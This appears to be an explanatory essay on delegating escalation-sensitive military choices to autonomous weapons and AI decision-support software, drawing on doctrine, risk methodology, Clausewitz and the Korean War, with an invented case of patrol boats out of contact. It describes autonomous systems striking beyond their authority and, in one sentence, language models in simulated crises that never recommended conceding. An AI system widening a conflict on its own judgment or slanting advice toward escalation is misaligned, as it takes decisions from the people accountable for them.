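# Delegating escalation-sensitive choices to AI-enabled military systems

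## Escalation, objectives and the chain of command

Delegating escalation-sensitive choices to AI-enabled military systems means letting autonomous weapons, or software that advises commanders, make or steer decisions whose main danger is that they may widen or intensify a war. Armed forces have long faced a similar problem with people. Any force that sends a ship or a patrol beyond easy reach of headquarters must decide what its people may do when something unexpected happens. Armed forces therefore have rules on who may accept the risk of a wider war and on keeping to a chosen objective once fighting starts. These rules are part of doctrine, the official guidance on how a force operates. Doctrine is less binding than law. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, US joint doctrine is official advice, and the commander's judgment is paramount. But doctrine was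 written for people, and it is an open question how much of it still applies when the subordinate is a machine.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV in June, quotes a passage from the new text about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the passage concerns a future force and the official was describing the present one.

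### Escalation and its three kinds

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition comes nearly word for word from *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study for the US Air Force (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), and *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) still builds on it. The last clause matters most because thresholds depend on what each side perceives, and the two sides may perceive different ones. In NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose cruise missiles for an air-defence target in western Bosnia for purely practical reasons. NATO had not used them before in that conflict, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the strike as a major escalation.

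Escalation is deliberate when the acting side intends it. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War hoping to strangle the British war economy, and accepted that this would escalate the war.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee how its action will affect the adversary. The Bosnian cruise missiles are one example. A far larger one is China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950, after UN forces had expelled the North Korean army from the South and driven north. Historians long thought that the UN approach to the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Decades later, Chinese records suggested that the real threshold was the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas, which UN troops had already crossed.

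Accidental escalation results from an error or malfunction. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Morgan and colleagues also call escalation accidental when forces act on purpose but without understanding what their leaders want, because orders were unclear or never arrived, even if their fire is accurate.

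Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. A government can deter deliberate escalation by threatening punishment or by denying the other side its gains. Deterrence does not work against inadvertent escalation, because the side that escalates does not realise it is doing so, but learning where the thresholds lie helps. Governments can guard against accidental escalation through training, reliable equipment, clear rules and firm control of their forces. The adversary, however, may be unable to tell which kind has occurred. Mazarr and colleagues expect it to presume, in a war or an intense crisis, that the act was deliberate.

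Escalation risk is the probability and consequence of an adversary responding to an action with more force or by widening the conflict. The political scientist Sara Plana proposes the term in *Keep the Spark from the Tinderbox* (2022), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, and wants officers to weigh it alongside the risks they already consider to the force, the mission and the strategy. An escalation-sensitive choice is a decision, at any rank, whose main danger is escalation. Quite junior personnel can face such choices. Plana writes that in March 2017 Russian aircraft mistakenly bombed Syrian Kurdish positions less than five miles from the American special forces advising the fighters, and that the Americans averted a crisis between two nuclear powers by deciding not to shoot the aircraft down.

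Such a risk must have a risk owner, the person accountable for accepting, avoiding, mitigating or transferring it. US forces have a common procedure for judging risks, the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology.

### Objectives, orders and who answers for them

A political objective is what a government fights for, and only political leaders may set or change it. A military objective is a result that commanders assign to forces because it serves the political objective. Lawyers use the same phrase differently, to mean a target that the law of war allows a force to attack. Nearly all wars are limited to some degree because the belligerents avoid certain places, targets or weapons. Morgan and colleagues note that even in the worst periods of the Second World War, most belligerents left neutral territory alone and refrained from using some weapons.

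A war's limits are linked to its objectives. A government with modest aims has reason to keep the fighting small, and a government that enlarges its aims may escalate the war even before its forces do anything new. This is one reason armed forces also have rules about objectives. The best known is maintenance of the aim, the principle of war that a force should choose a clear aim and not be diverted from it.

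Objectives reach the people who fight through the chain of command, the line of superiors and subordinates that runs from the political leadership down to the crew of a single boat. NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, quotes a definition of command as the authority a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". Commanders have to delegate some of this authority, but an older U.S. Army manual states that "they cannot delegate responsibility". The subordinate answers to the commander for how the authority is used, and the commander remains answerable for what the subordinate does with it. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) likewise treats responsibility, authority and accountability as separate things that a commander has. Delegating to a person therefore adds someone who is answerable while the commander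 remains so, but it is doubtful that delegating to a machine adds anyone.

The scope of delegated authority depends on the orders that come with it. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan fails. Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where and against whom a force may fight. Pre-delegation is authority given in advance by a superior to act under stated conditions without asking again, such as permission to fire on any aircraft that enters a certain zone. Plana proposes that commanders write guidance on escalation, including which targets and actions are off limits, into both the intent and the rules of engagement, because a future war might cut units off from senior officers.

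In mission command, superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to decide how. Prussian generals developed it in the nineteenth century, largely because distances and speeds had grown too great for one headquarters to direct a battle. The key phrase in the 2012 edition of the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* is "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force pilot and strategist, compared the German version to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave him wide freedom in how to do it.

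Armies disagree in practice about how much mission command delegates. NATO defines it as centralised intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and command, objects that every army decentralises execution, including the Russian one, so mission command is distinctive only if subordinates also make decisions. The objection seems right, and it makes any comparison with machines more important. Unlike a missile, which only executes, a subordinate under mission command has to work out what the superior would want in a situation the superior did not describe.

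### Weapons that select targets and software that ranks options

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in US forces. The 2012 version referred to "a human operator" and the new one refers only to "an operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new directive defines an operator as a person, so little has changed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full definition, which includes weapons that a supervising operator could override, provided they need no further action from the operator to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets,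 that an operator has selected.

The line between the two is not sharp. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators reportedly have a person approve each attack. Autonomy therefore depends partly on how a weapon is built and partly on what a force permits it to do. The Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s. The Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, reportedly selects and attacks targets even where jamming has cut off radio control. The American wording may change, since a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

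A decision-support system is software that analyses information or proposes targets or courses of action to a person who formally decides. Such systems run simulations, quantify risks and compare more options in less time than a staff could. The directive does not cover them because they are not weapons. Their best-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency of users to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders under time pressure will be most prone to it.

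### The strait: an invented case

In a hypothetical case, two states are fighting a limited war, and one of them has ten armed, uncrewed patrol boats in a strait, with orders to keep it open. Its government has avoided attacking the enemy mainland. The boats lose contact with headquarters. Then a radar battery on the enemy mainland stops sweeping the sea and tracks them continuously, as it would before a missile launch.

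A strike on the battery would be lawful, because a military radar is a legitimate target and the boats' rules of engagement allow self-defence. It would also make tactical sense, because it would remove the threat and help keep the strait open. But it would extend the war to the enemy mainland for the first time, and Mazarr and colleagues list attacks on areas previously out of bounds among the actions likely to produce escalation. Radars are also sensitive targets. Morgan and colleagues recount a warning from the political scientist Barry Posen in the 1980s that NATO attacks on Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines might make Moscow fear a nuclear first strike. Holding fire might mean losing the boats, and perhaps the strait, but no crew would die.

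If these were American boats, the U.S. Department of Defense directive would partly answer the question. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within an area and under constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and otherwise to break off or request operator input. With the link down, the weapon cannot get that input. Whether it should break off depends on whether anyone entered the mainland as a limit. Some weapons that defend uncrewed vessels are also exempt from the directive's senior approval process, but only if an operator supervises them, and the boats have lost that supervision.

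The strike could be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental escalation, depending on what the commander expected and whether the software identified the radar correctly. It would be deliberate if the commander had pre-delegated attacks on any radar that locks on, knowing that this included radars on the mainland and accepting that the war would widen. It would be inadvertent if the commander had the mainland in mind but regarded such a strike as routine self-defence that the enemy would not treat as an escalation. It would be accidental if the software mistook a harmless coastal radar for one that guides missiles. The boats would do the same thing in all three cases, and the enemy would have much the same evidence for telling them apart.

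In a second stage of the case, the government has reduced its aim to a ceasefire line, but headquarters has had no way to tell the boats. The only problem with the boats' orders is that they are out of date. The boats are still keeping the strait open for a purpose the government may have given up, and a strike on the mainland could now wreck the ceasefire the government wants.

The same choice can arise at a headquarters that is in contact with its forces. A decision-support system ranks the strike on the radar battery first among the available options, and an officer must approve the strike before it goes ahead. In this case a person formally decides, but it is unclear how much of the judgement is the officer's own, and whether an officer of that rank may accept the risk of a wider war at all.

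Every version raises two questions: who accepts the escalation risk, and who or what is allowed to judge whether the objective still holds or now calls for something other than the orders as written. Answering one does not settle the other. For example, a commander may have properly accepted the risk of a mainland strike last week for an aim that the government has since dropped.

The question has three main answers. The first would give AI systems the discretion of a trusted junior officer, so the boats could act within the commander's intent. The second treats them as tools, so whoever authorises their use is responsible for every strike and must set their limits accordingly. The third reserves escalation-sensitive choices for people, so the boats may not strike the mainland until a person with the authority to widen the war decides they should.

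## What doctrine says about accepting escalation risk

US forces have a written procedure, the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, for deciding who accepts a military risk and on what grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis* (2016) established it, along with a common vocabulary, so that the Chairman, the country's most senior officer, could assess risks consistently and quickly. The current edition of the manual, CJCSM 3105.01C, dates from 10 July 2026. It covers every kind of military risk, including the risk of a wider war.

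### How the method works

The manual treats risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its consequence. The staff first frames the problem by identifying what the force values, what might harm it, and over what period. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and rates the risk as low, moderate, significant, or high. Software could do much of this analysis. The commander then has to judge whether the operation justifies a risk of that level, and choose a response. Throughout, staffs and commanders are supposed to tell one another how they see the risk, so that superiors know at the time what risks their subordinates are accepting on their behalf.

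Each risk has a named owner, who can accept, avoid, mitigate, transfer or exploit it. In the strait, the owner would accept the risk by leaving the boats free to hit the radar battery despite the chance that the enemy widens the war. The owner could avoid it by forbidding strikes on the mainland, or mitigate it by letting the boats jam the radar but not fire on it, though jamming may provoke the enemy too. The owner could also transfer it by passing the decision to a higher headquarters, or exploit it by letting the enemy worry about what the boats might do. A transfer needs a recipient who can be held accountable, so an owner who hands the choice to the boats has accepted the risk, perhaps without noticing, rather than transferred it.

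The manual also has a template for stating a risk in words. For the strait, the entry might run as follows:

> If the boats strike the mainland radar battery while out of contact, the enemy may attack our territory in return, and a limited war may become a general one. The probability is low but poorly known, and the consequence would be extreme. The risk lasts until contact returns. The theatre commander owns the risk unless the government has kept the decision for itself.

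A competent staff could write most of this before the boats sailed. The probability is the weakest entry because it depends on how the enemy's leaders would see the strike. The owner entry is the most likely to be left blank, because a commander who never imagined a mainland radar tracking the boats would have had no reason to name one.

Commanders also have to count the risk of inaction. The strait therefore needs another entry, in which the boats hold fire, the battery destroys them and the enemy closes the strait. Without it, holding fire would appear to carry no risk. The manual also allows for calculated risk, which a commander takes knowingly because the likely gain justifies it. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz told his US Navy carrier commanders to be governed by calculated risk, meaning that they should not expose their ships to a superior force without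 a good prospect of doing it greater damage. They could apply that test because they were comparing ships with ships, but a commander weighing ten patrol boats against a wider war has no such common measure.

### What the numbers can settle

An example with invented figures shows how much the decision depends on that missing measure. Suppose a staff rates the loss of the strait at 10 units of harm and a general war at 200. If the boats hold fire, the chance of losing the strait is 50 per cent, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Suppose also that a strike would remove this danger but might start the general war. At a 2 per cent chance of war, the strike's expected harm is 0.02 × 200 = 4, and the strike looks better. At 3 per cent it is 6, and holding fire looks better. The break-even point is 2.5 per cent. Nobody can tell a 2 per cent chance of general war from a 3 per cent chance.

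The staff's figure of 200 for a general war is just as doubtful, for a different reason. If a general war is twice as bad as they assumed, the break-even probability falls to 1.25 per cent. How much worse a general war would be than losing a strait depends on what the country is willing to suffer and for what, which radar data cannot settle. Under the manual, numerical analysis informs the commander's judgement but does not replace it, and the arithmetic suggests that this rule reflects more than commanders' professional pride.

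Chinese strategists seem more confident than American ones that escalation can be controlled. *PRC Views On Controlling Escalation In A Conflict* (Kaufman, 2023) describes two decades of civilian and military writing that shares a belief that escalation can be forecast, calculated and managed with systematic, quantitative methods, which would also eliminate human error. Kaufman suggests that Chinese planners are more averse to uncertainty than to risk. Planners who think this way have a strong reason to want software in the decision, because they expect it to remove uncertainty. On the American view, much of the uncertainty would remain, and the software might only make it harder to see.

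RAND researchers, working for the US Army, developed a framework for assessing how escalatory a particular US policy action might be. CNA (2020), a US research organisation, designed a five-phase process for managing nuclear escalation, with questions in each phase meant to challenge users' assumptions. Analysts who use the same framework can still disagree. For CSIS's *Project Atom 2025*, a series on escalation with China, contributors wrote separate strategies using a common framework that covered stakes, escalation risks, and military and diplomatic tools. They agreed on US and Chinese objectives and on the importance of deterrence, but disagreed about how useful nuclear weapons are for it.

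### Why the decision tends to move upward

In the manual, military risk concerns whether the force can carry out its mission and what it may lose in trying. Military strategic risk concerns harm to the country and its interests from military-related events. An action can reduce one while increasing the other, as the strike in the strait does by lowering military risk but raising military strategic risk. A local commander is trained and equipped to judge the military risk, but most of the people who would bear the strategic risk, and much of the information about it, are elsewhere.

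The manual quotes General Omar Bradley, who was Chairman of the Joint Chiefs when President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, in 1951. MacArthur had publicly pressed for carrying the war to China. Bradley told the Senate that the Joint Chiefs, who had to consider the whole world, were better placed than any single theatre commander to assess the risk of general war, and knew best what forces the country had left to meet it. Even if MacArthur understood Korea better than anyone in Washington, an attack on China might have drawn in the Soviet Union, and the United States would then have needed its forces in Europe.

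Bradley was defending his own institution, and its record in Korea was mixed. The Joint Chiefs and the president had approved the earlier decision to cross the 38th parallel, which was apparently the real threshold for Chinese intervention. They had the proper authority and a wide view, but they still misjudged the adversary. Bradley's argument therefore supports only the conclusion that senior leaders are better placed to compare the stakes in one theatre with those everywhere else, and that they alone have the authority to risk all of them. They may be no better at predicting what the adversary will do.

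Moving the decision upward also takes time. An article from the Marine Corps Association (2025) argues that the Marines' system for delegating authorities is slow and depends on communications, and that complicated authorities make commanders hesitate to use capabilities they are already allowed to use. The boats in the strait are an extreme example because they have lost communications and cannot use such a system at all. The usual remedy is pre-delegation, which governments have sometimes used even for nuclear weapons. The superior still owns the risk, provided that they actually considered the case that later arises.

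### What junior commanders are told

In her paper for CNAS, Plana argues that US forces give too little guidance on escalation to people who must make decisions while cut off from headquarters. She traces the gap to the decades after the Cold War, when US forces mostly fought insurgents, terrorists and weaker states, and expects it to matter much more against an opponent of nearly equal strength. She wants any escalation by US forces to be deliberate.

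She wants the commander's intent and rules of engagement to include guidelines on escalation. These would list forbidden targets and actions, and state when a unit is expected to escalate or de-escalate and how it should respond if the adversary escalates, deliberately or not. Officers would practise using the guidelines in exercises where the opposing team reads an innocent move as hostile and escalates in response. In exercises for special forces, she suggests, the local partners they advise should unexpectedly attack a rival power's troops. With enough practice, she expects officers to ask before any order how the enemy might perceive it and whether that perception fits the strategy.

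In the strait example, a single line in the orders forbidding strikes on the mainland would have settled the matter before the boats lost contact. Forbidden targets are also the easiest part of her proposal for software to follow, since it can check a boundary on a map. The two questions are harder to turn into a rule, because to answer them an officer has to imagine the strike from the other side and then compare the result with a strategy that may exist only as a paragraph of prose.

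Doctrine has moved some way towards her position since 2022. The July 2026 risk manual lists "potential for escalation" among planners' concerns, so a staff that follows it should at least raise the subject. That still falls short of guidelines for a unit, because a planner can note the danger, rate it and file it without changing the orders of the boat or patrol that will face it. It is hard for an outsider to establish whether the latest edition of JP 3-0, the main joint publication on operations, goes further. According to a note on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), an official chart of the series, only holders of a CAC, the identity card that military personnel and some contractors carry, can access current publications online. Public evidence that joint doctrine has adopted her guidelines is therefore lacking, but the restricted publications may contain them.

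The political climate may be less favourable to Plana's proposal than doctrine is. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" in the operation against Iran at a briefing on 2 March. In a 2024 book, he had complained that "academic" rules restricted American fighters. He did not mention escalation guidelines in these remarks, and he might not consider a short list of forbidden targets academic. Still, the proposal adds instructions to rules of engagement that Hegseth wants to reduce.

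### The argument for taking the risk

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about threats, saw that the risk of escalation could be useful as well as dangerous. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he described confrontation between nuclear powers as a competition in risk-taking. Neither side can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because it would destroy itself too. But it can take a step that makes such a war somewhat more likely to start through error or loss of control, and leave the other side to decide whether to go on. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. One can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where the footing is poor, without intending to jump.

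In a simple model, let S be what a side gains by standing firm instead of backing down, and D the extra harm it suffers if standing firm leads to war. If the probability of war is p, standing firm is worthwhile when (1 − p) × S is greater than p × D, or equivalently when p is below S / (S + D). With S at 10 and D at 190, a side should tolerate a risk of up to 5 per cent. If it cares twice as much about the outcome, so that S is 20, the limit rises to about 9.5 per cent. The side with more at stake can bear more risk, and may win even if it is weaker, provided its opponent believes it will bear that risk.

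Admiral Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation think that American officers have forgotten this. In *The Need for Our National Security Professionals to Refocus* (2024), they describe great-power crises in almost the same words as Schelling, and say they have watched officers in wargame after wargame use "escalatory" to mean "bad". They remark that the only completely de-escalatory step is to surrender.

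In one game, generals and admirals advised the president of Blue, the American side, after the opponent, Red, had used a few low-yield nuclear weapons against a country that was not a treaty ally. They chose to continue conventional support. Two moves later, Red had set off 41 nuclear weapons, some on treaty allies, and the players decided that a nuclear response was now warranted, but that Blue's allies should carry it out. In the other game, mid-grade officers kept aircraft and ground forces out of the region before a war for fear of provoking Red. By the time Red was overrunning the ally, reinforcements could not get there. One colonel said afterwards he wished they had sent the forces in the first move.

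Richard and Peters explain both results in the same way. An aggressor that wants to overturn the existing order works out the likely response before it moves, and has already allowed for a restrained one. The defender has to do something unexpected to change the aggressor's mind. A defender who avoids every risk early, when the stakes are lower, may later have to choose between a far more dangerous step and defeat. They add that escalation must not be "too hot", which would make it unbelievable or provoke something worse, or "too cold", which would change nothing.

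The two games are weak evidence, because Richard and Peters picked them to make a point and report no rerun in which Blue escalated early and did better. Their argument about trade-offs is stronger, and it raises a problem for anyone who hopes to limit escalation in the strait by programming the boats never to fire on the mainland. Once the enemy learns of that limit, it can put its radars and missiles on the shore and safely use them against the boats. Restraint built into a machine may be easier to discover and exploit than restraint that depends on a captain's mood.

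### The reply from inadvertent escalation

Richard and Peters have in mind an adversary that calculates carefully. Research on inadvertent escalation starts from an adversary that has misread the situation, in which case a bold step can have the opposite of the effect Richard and Peters intend. Plana's example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. US ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, and President Kennedy worried that the Soviets would take them for an attack. The submarine's officers could not tell that the charges were a signal. They thought they were under attack and seriously considered using a nuclear torpedo. Foreign Affairs (2024) lists several other ways scholars think a war nobody chose could start, including technical failures, unauthorised acts by officers, and military moves with so much momentum that leaders cannot back away.

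There is also evidence that American players can be too bold. *Avoiding the Brink* (2023), a CNAS report by Stacie Pettyjohn and Hannah Dennis, describes two exploratory tabletop exercises on a war over Taiwan. It found that many players on the American side put undue faith in the larger US nuclear arsenal and had trouble believing that China would cross the nuclear threshold. These players do not fit Richard and Peters's description of timid officers. As Richard and Peters would predict, however, the Chinese teams were willing to consider limited nuclear use because they did not expect the Americans to reply in kind. Both sides doubted the other's threats and thought they could control what followed.

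Two exercises are too few to establish which error is more common, but they show that the right amount of risk depends on the kind of adversary, and officers are likely to be biased in judging that. Plana cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who noted in 1968 that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. An officer with that tendency will attribute calculated aggression to the radar battery's crew and choose the bold response, when the crew may simply be frightened of the boats.

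The two camps differ less than they seem to on who should decide whether to escalate. Richard and Peters want officers who understand the nation's stakes, limits and objectives, and who know what peace they want at the end. In Schelling's analogy, the climber must know how near the edge he is and must himself choose to step closer. If a patrol boat escalates without a decision by its government, that government is running a risk that it did not choose and may not even know about. Neither argument gives the commander on the spot a reason to widen a war on his own initiative.

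### What it takes to accept the risk

To accept an escalation risk under this doctrine, a person must know enough to judge it, including the enemy's likely reaction and their own government's limits and aims. Perfect knowledge cannot be the standard, since Washington did not have it in 1950, but someone who has never considered how a strike will look to the enemy has overlooked the risk rather than accepted it. The person also needs authority over what is at stake. A lieutenant may be entitled to risk a boat but not a general war, even if he correctly guesses the enemy's reaction. Finally, the person must be answerable afterwards, able to explain the decision to a superior and to lose a command over it, as MacArthur did.

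A chain of command can divide these requirements among several people. An analyst may know the enemy best, a minister may hold the authority, and the officer at sea may see the radar. Software could take over part of the analyst's work, perhaps a large part in time, but forecasting better would not give it authority over the war or make it answerable for the result. The boats can properly strike the mainland only if somebody with that authority accepted the risk before they lost contact, knowing that such a case might arise. If nobody did, the strike has no risk owner, even if the missile is accurate and the software's estimate of the threat is sound. The same standard would apply to a fleet of many boats, where small risks add up.

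## What doctrine says about keeping or changing the objective

A commander accepts the risk of a wider war for the sake of an objective, and governments sometimes change that objective during the fighting. The principle that covers such cases, maintenance of the aim, allows a good deal of change, but only some people may make it. The name suggests a stricter rule, that a force should never give up its purpose. A machine could follow that stricter rule more easily than a person, since software does not get tired or ambitious.

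### British, American and NATO wording

The sixth edition of *UK Defence Doctrine* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2022) lists ten principles of war. Selection and maintenance of the aim is the "master principle" and always comes first, while the weight of the other nine varies with the situation. Selecting and maintaining the aim provides focus, gives commanders a reference point for judging progress, prevents unnecessary activity and saves resources.

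The stress on the aim goes back to 1948, when the British Chiefs of Staff restated the principles of war after two world wars. *The Principles of War*, an Australian Army article explaining the restatement to officers, says that the Chiefs emphasised the aim "in the strongest possible terms". They changed little else, apart from adding morale and administration to the list.

The American counterpart is the principle of the objective, which in its familiar form requires commanders to direct every military operation towards a clearly defined, decisive and attainable objective. The word "attainable" matters here because an objective that was within reach in June may be out of reach by December. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) includes "definition of objectives" among twelve principles of joint and multinational operations, and adds that none of the twelve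 is absolute. Britain also publishes NATO's senior doctrine, *AJP-01*, with national additions that take precedence where terms differ, so a British officer in a NATO operation can draw on both sets of terms.

Only the British name for the principle mentions keeping the aim. The American and NATO wording is about having a clear objective.

### What the principle guards against

One danger is being diverted from the objective. According to *The Principles of War*, Germany and Austria drew the Allies into secondary campaigns in the Near and Middle East and around the edges of Europe during the First World War, tying up far more Allied forces than their own. Allied leaders remembered this in the Second World War. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the American public wanted revenge in the Pacific, but the Allies decided to concentrate on Germany, the more dangerous enemy, and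 to send the Pacific only the minimum needed to protect bases and resources there. They also resisted pressure to invade France before they were ready. The article makes the Allies look more consistent than they were, since American generals at the time objected to the landings in North Africa as another diversion. Even so, both sides of that argument could be judged against the Allies' stated aim.

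Gradual drift in the objective is harder to notice because no single step looks like a change of purpose. American troops landed in Somalia in December 1992 to protect deliveries of food. By the following summer they were hunting a militia leader. There were reasons for each step, and the UN Security Council approved the larger ones, but few people would have proposed the hunt at the start.

Success can also tempt a force to pursue more than it went to war for. In 1866 Prussia fought Austria over which of them would dominate Germany, and won the decisive battle within weeks. *Determining Political Objectives* (Vego, 2025) describes how King William I and his senior generals then wanted more from the victory than Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, had sought. Bismarck already had what he wanted in northern Germany, and he thought that a longer war might bring in France and that a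 humiliated Austria would be a bad neighbour. A triumphal march into Vienna would have pleased the soldiers, he wrote, but "it was not necessary to our policy". He got his moderate peace. Five years later Prussia took two provinces from France, and the French never accepted the loss.

An autonomous force might be less tempted than Moltke's generals were to parade through an enemy capital, because it has no desire for one. But its objective could still widen gradually. A patrol boat ordered to attack anything that threatens the strait could move from enemy patrol craft to coastal launchers and then to the radars behind them, and each target would fit the orders.

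### Whether doctrine forbids a change of aim

Doctrine allows governments to change the objective. The UK Ministry of Defence says that the principles of war are not rules to follow rigidly, and lists flexibility as one of them. It accepts that chance, political reality or a poor understanding of the situation may prevent a government from choosing a single aim at the outset. It also expects strategy to adapt to the adversary's actions and to unforeseen events. It says the government should make every effort to keep its original policy ends, but that these "may need to be rethought".

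Vego, who teaches at the U.S. Naval War College, goes further and thinks political leaders should modify or even abandon their objectives whenever conditions change drastically, to avoid wasting their strength on something their forces cannot achieve. Both sides in Ukraine revised their objectives within months of the Russian invasion in February 2022. After failing to take Kyiv and Kharkiv, Russia narrowed its objectives to the provinces of Donetsk, Luhansk and Kherson. Ukraine at first fought for its existence, but in May its foreign minister announced a new objective of forcing the Russians out of all the territory they occupied in the Donbas, the country's industrial east.

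For governments, the strict reading holds only as a presumption. A government needs a reason to change its aim, and a week of setbacks at the front is seldom enough. The strict reading is much closer to the truth for subordinates, since nothing in these texts allows a ship's captain to change the aim of the war.

### Clausewitz on giving up an aim

The reasoning behind this is older than the doctrine. In the first chapter of *On War*, Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, treats war as a continuation of policy. He argues that a real war is never a single short blow, so it lasts long enough for a government to steer it, and that the war's original purpose should continue to guide it. In the second chapter, he writes that the value of the political object determines how much a state should sacrifice for it and for how long. When the required sacrifice exceeds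 that value, "the object must be given up, and peace will be the result". He also observes that political views change a great deal during a war, because they depend on how it is going and what seems likely to happen next.

His rule is less simple than it sounds, because he mentions both the effort already spent and the effort still to come. A government should compare the value of its aim with only the remaining effort, because stopping would not recover what it has already spent. Suppose an aim is worth 100 units of effort to a government that has spent 80 so far and would need another 50 to finish the war. It should go on, even though the total of 130 exceeds 100, because the remaining 50 is less than the aim is worth. If finishing would take another 120, it should stop, however much or little it has already spent.

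Past losses are still evidence about future ones. Clausewitz's example is the Seven Years' War, in which Frederick the Great of Prussia was too weak to overthrow Austria but made the war so long and expensive that his enemies, who had expected to spend far less, made peace. Losses can also lead a government to keep an aim it should give up, because it is hard to tell the families of thousands of dead soldiers that the aim was not worth it. An adviser that never recommended conceding, like some language models in simulated crises, would make that mistake more likely.

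Clausewitz also admired persistence. He thought that strategy is simple, but that carrying out a plan without being thrown off course "by thousands of diversions" takes great strength of character. Nielsen (2001), in *Political Control Over the Use of Force*, a study of Clausewitz's views on civilian leaders and generals, reconciles this with his acceptance of change. A commander must resist diversions, among other pressures, while carrying out the plan. The government decides the purpose of the war and must keep comparing effort with value for as long as the fighting lasts. Clausewitz knew that governments can be vain or selfish, but he assumed for the sake of his theory that policy represents the whole community, and concluded that the military point of view must be subordinate to it.

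Readers should be a little careful with Clausewitz, because he left much of *On War* unrevised. Nielsen repeats the French scholar Raymond Aron's warning that anyone can find what they want in it by choosing the right quotations. The idea that policy governs war can be attributed to him more safely than most, because it is the subject of the opening chapter, the only one he said he was satisfied with.

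### Reassessment and termination in planning

Planning doctrine makes this routine. NATO describes a typical joint operation as a series of stages that may overlap, from analysing the problem to bringing the troops home. During the operation, the staff is supposed to assess and review it continuously, and the commander adjusts how the force conducts it. Termination is a separate stage. Before it begins, commanders should consider what happens once they have achieved the objectives, because at some point military action stops being the main effort. The force may then need a different mission, or another force may have to take over and protect what the first one gained. NATO includes "political redirection" among the reasons troops may need more training during an operation.

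If a staff assessment shows that the convoys are getting through, or that they are not and another route would be better, the commander can act on it. If it suggests that the objective is no longer worth pursuing, the commander's role is to report this upwards, because setting the alliance's objectives is a political decision for the member governments, meeting in the North Atlantic Council.

The boats have orders to keep the strait open, but the orders include no end date or conditions for ending the mission.

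### Korea, 1950 to 1951

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States and the United Nations set out to repel the attack and restore the border at the 38th parallel. In September MacArthur landed a force at Inchon, far behind the front, and the North Korean army in the South collapsed. Washington then enlarged its aim. At the end of September the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to destroy the North Korean army and allowed him to cross the parallel, and in October the UN General Assembly called for a unified Korea. Vego classes the new American objective as unlimited because it meant eliminating the North Korean regime.

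MacArthur could operate in the North only if no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered it, and if neither country had announced that it would enter or threatened to oppose him there. In early October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would act if American troops crossed into the North. Officials in Washington took this for a bluff. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs loosened the conditions. If large Chinese units appeared, MacArthur should continue as long as he judged he had a reasonable chance of success. He still needed permission from Washington to attack anything inside China.

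These orders resemble what a careful commander might give to the boats, including the protection of the mainland. They also show where such orders can fail. An officer could check, at least in principle, whether Chinese divisions were in North Korea. The order listed a threat alongside that condition, but whether Zhou's message counted as one depended on how seriously Washington took him.

Chinese forces attacked in late October, attacked again in much greater strength a month later, and drove the UN army out of the North. Unifying Korea would now have taken more than Washington was willing to commit. But the American government didn't settle on restoring the old border until May 1951. Vego attributes the delay to great confusion. In the meantime, neither the Joint Chiefs nor the State Department could offer a clear political objective. MacArthur protested that he would not send men to die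 by the thousands in such a "vacuum" of policy, and the Joint Chiefs made a similar complaint.

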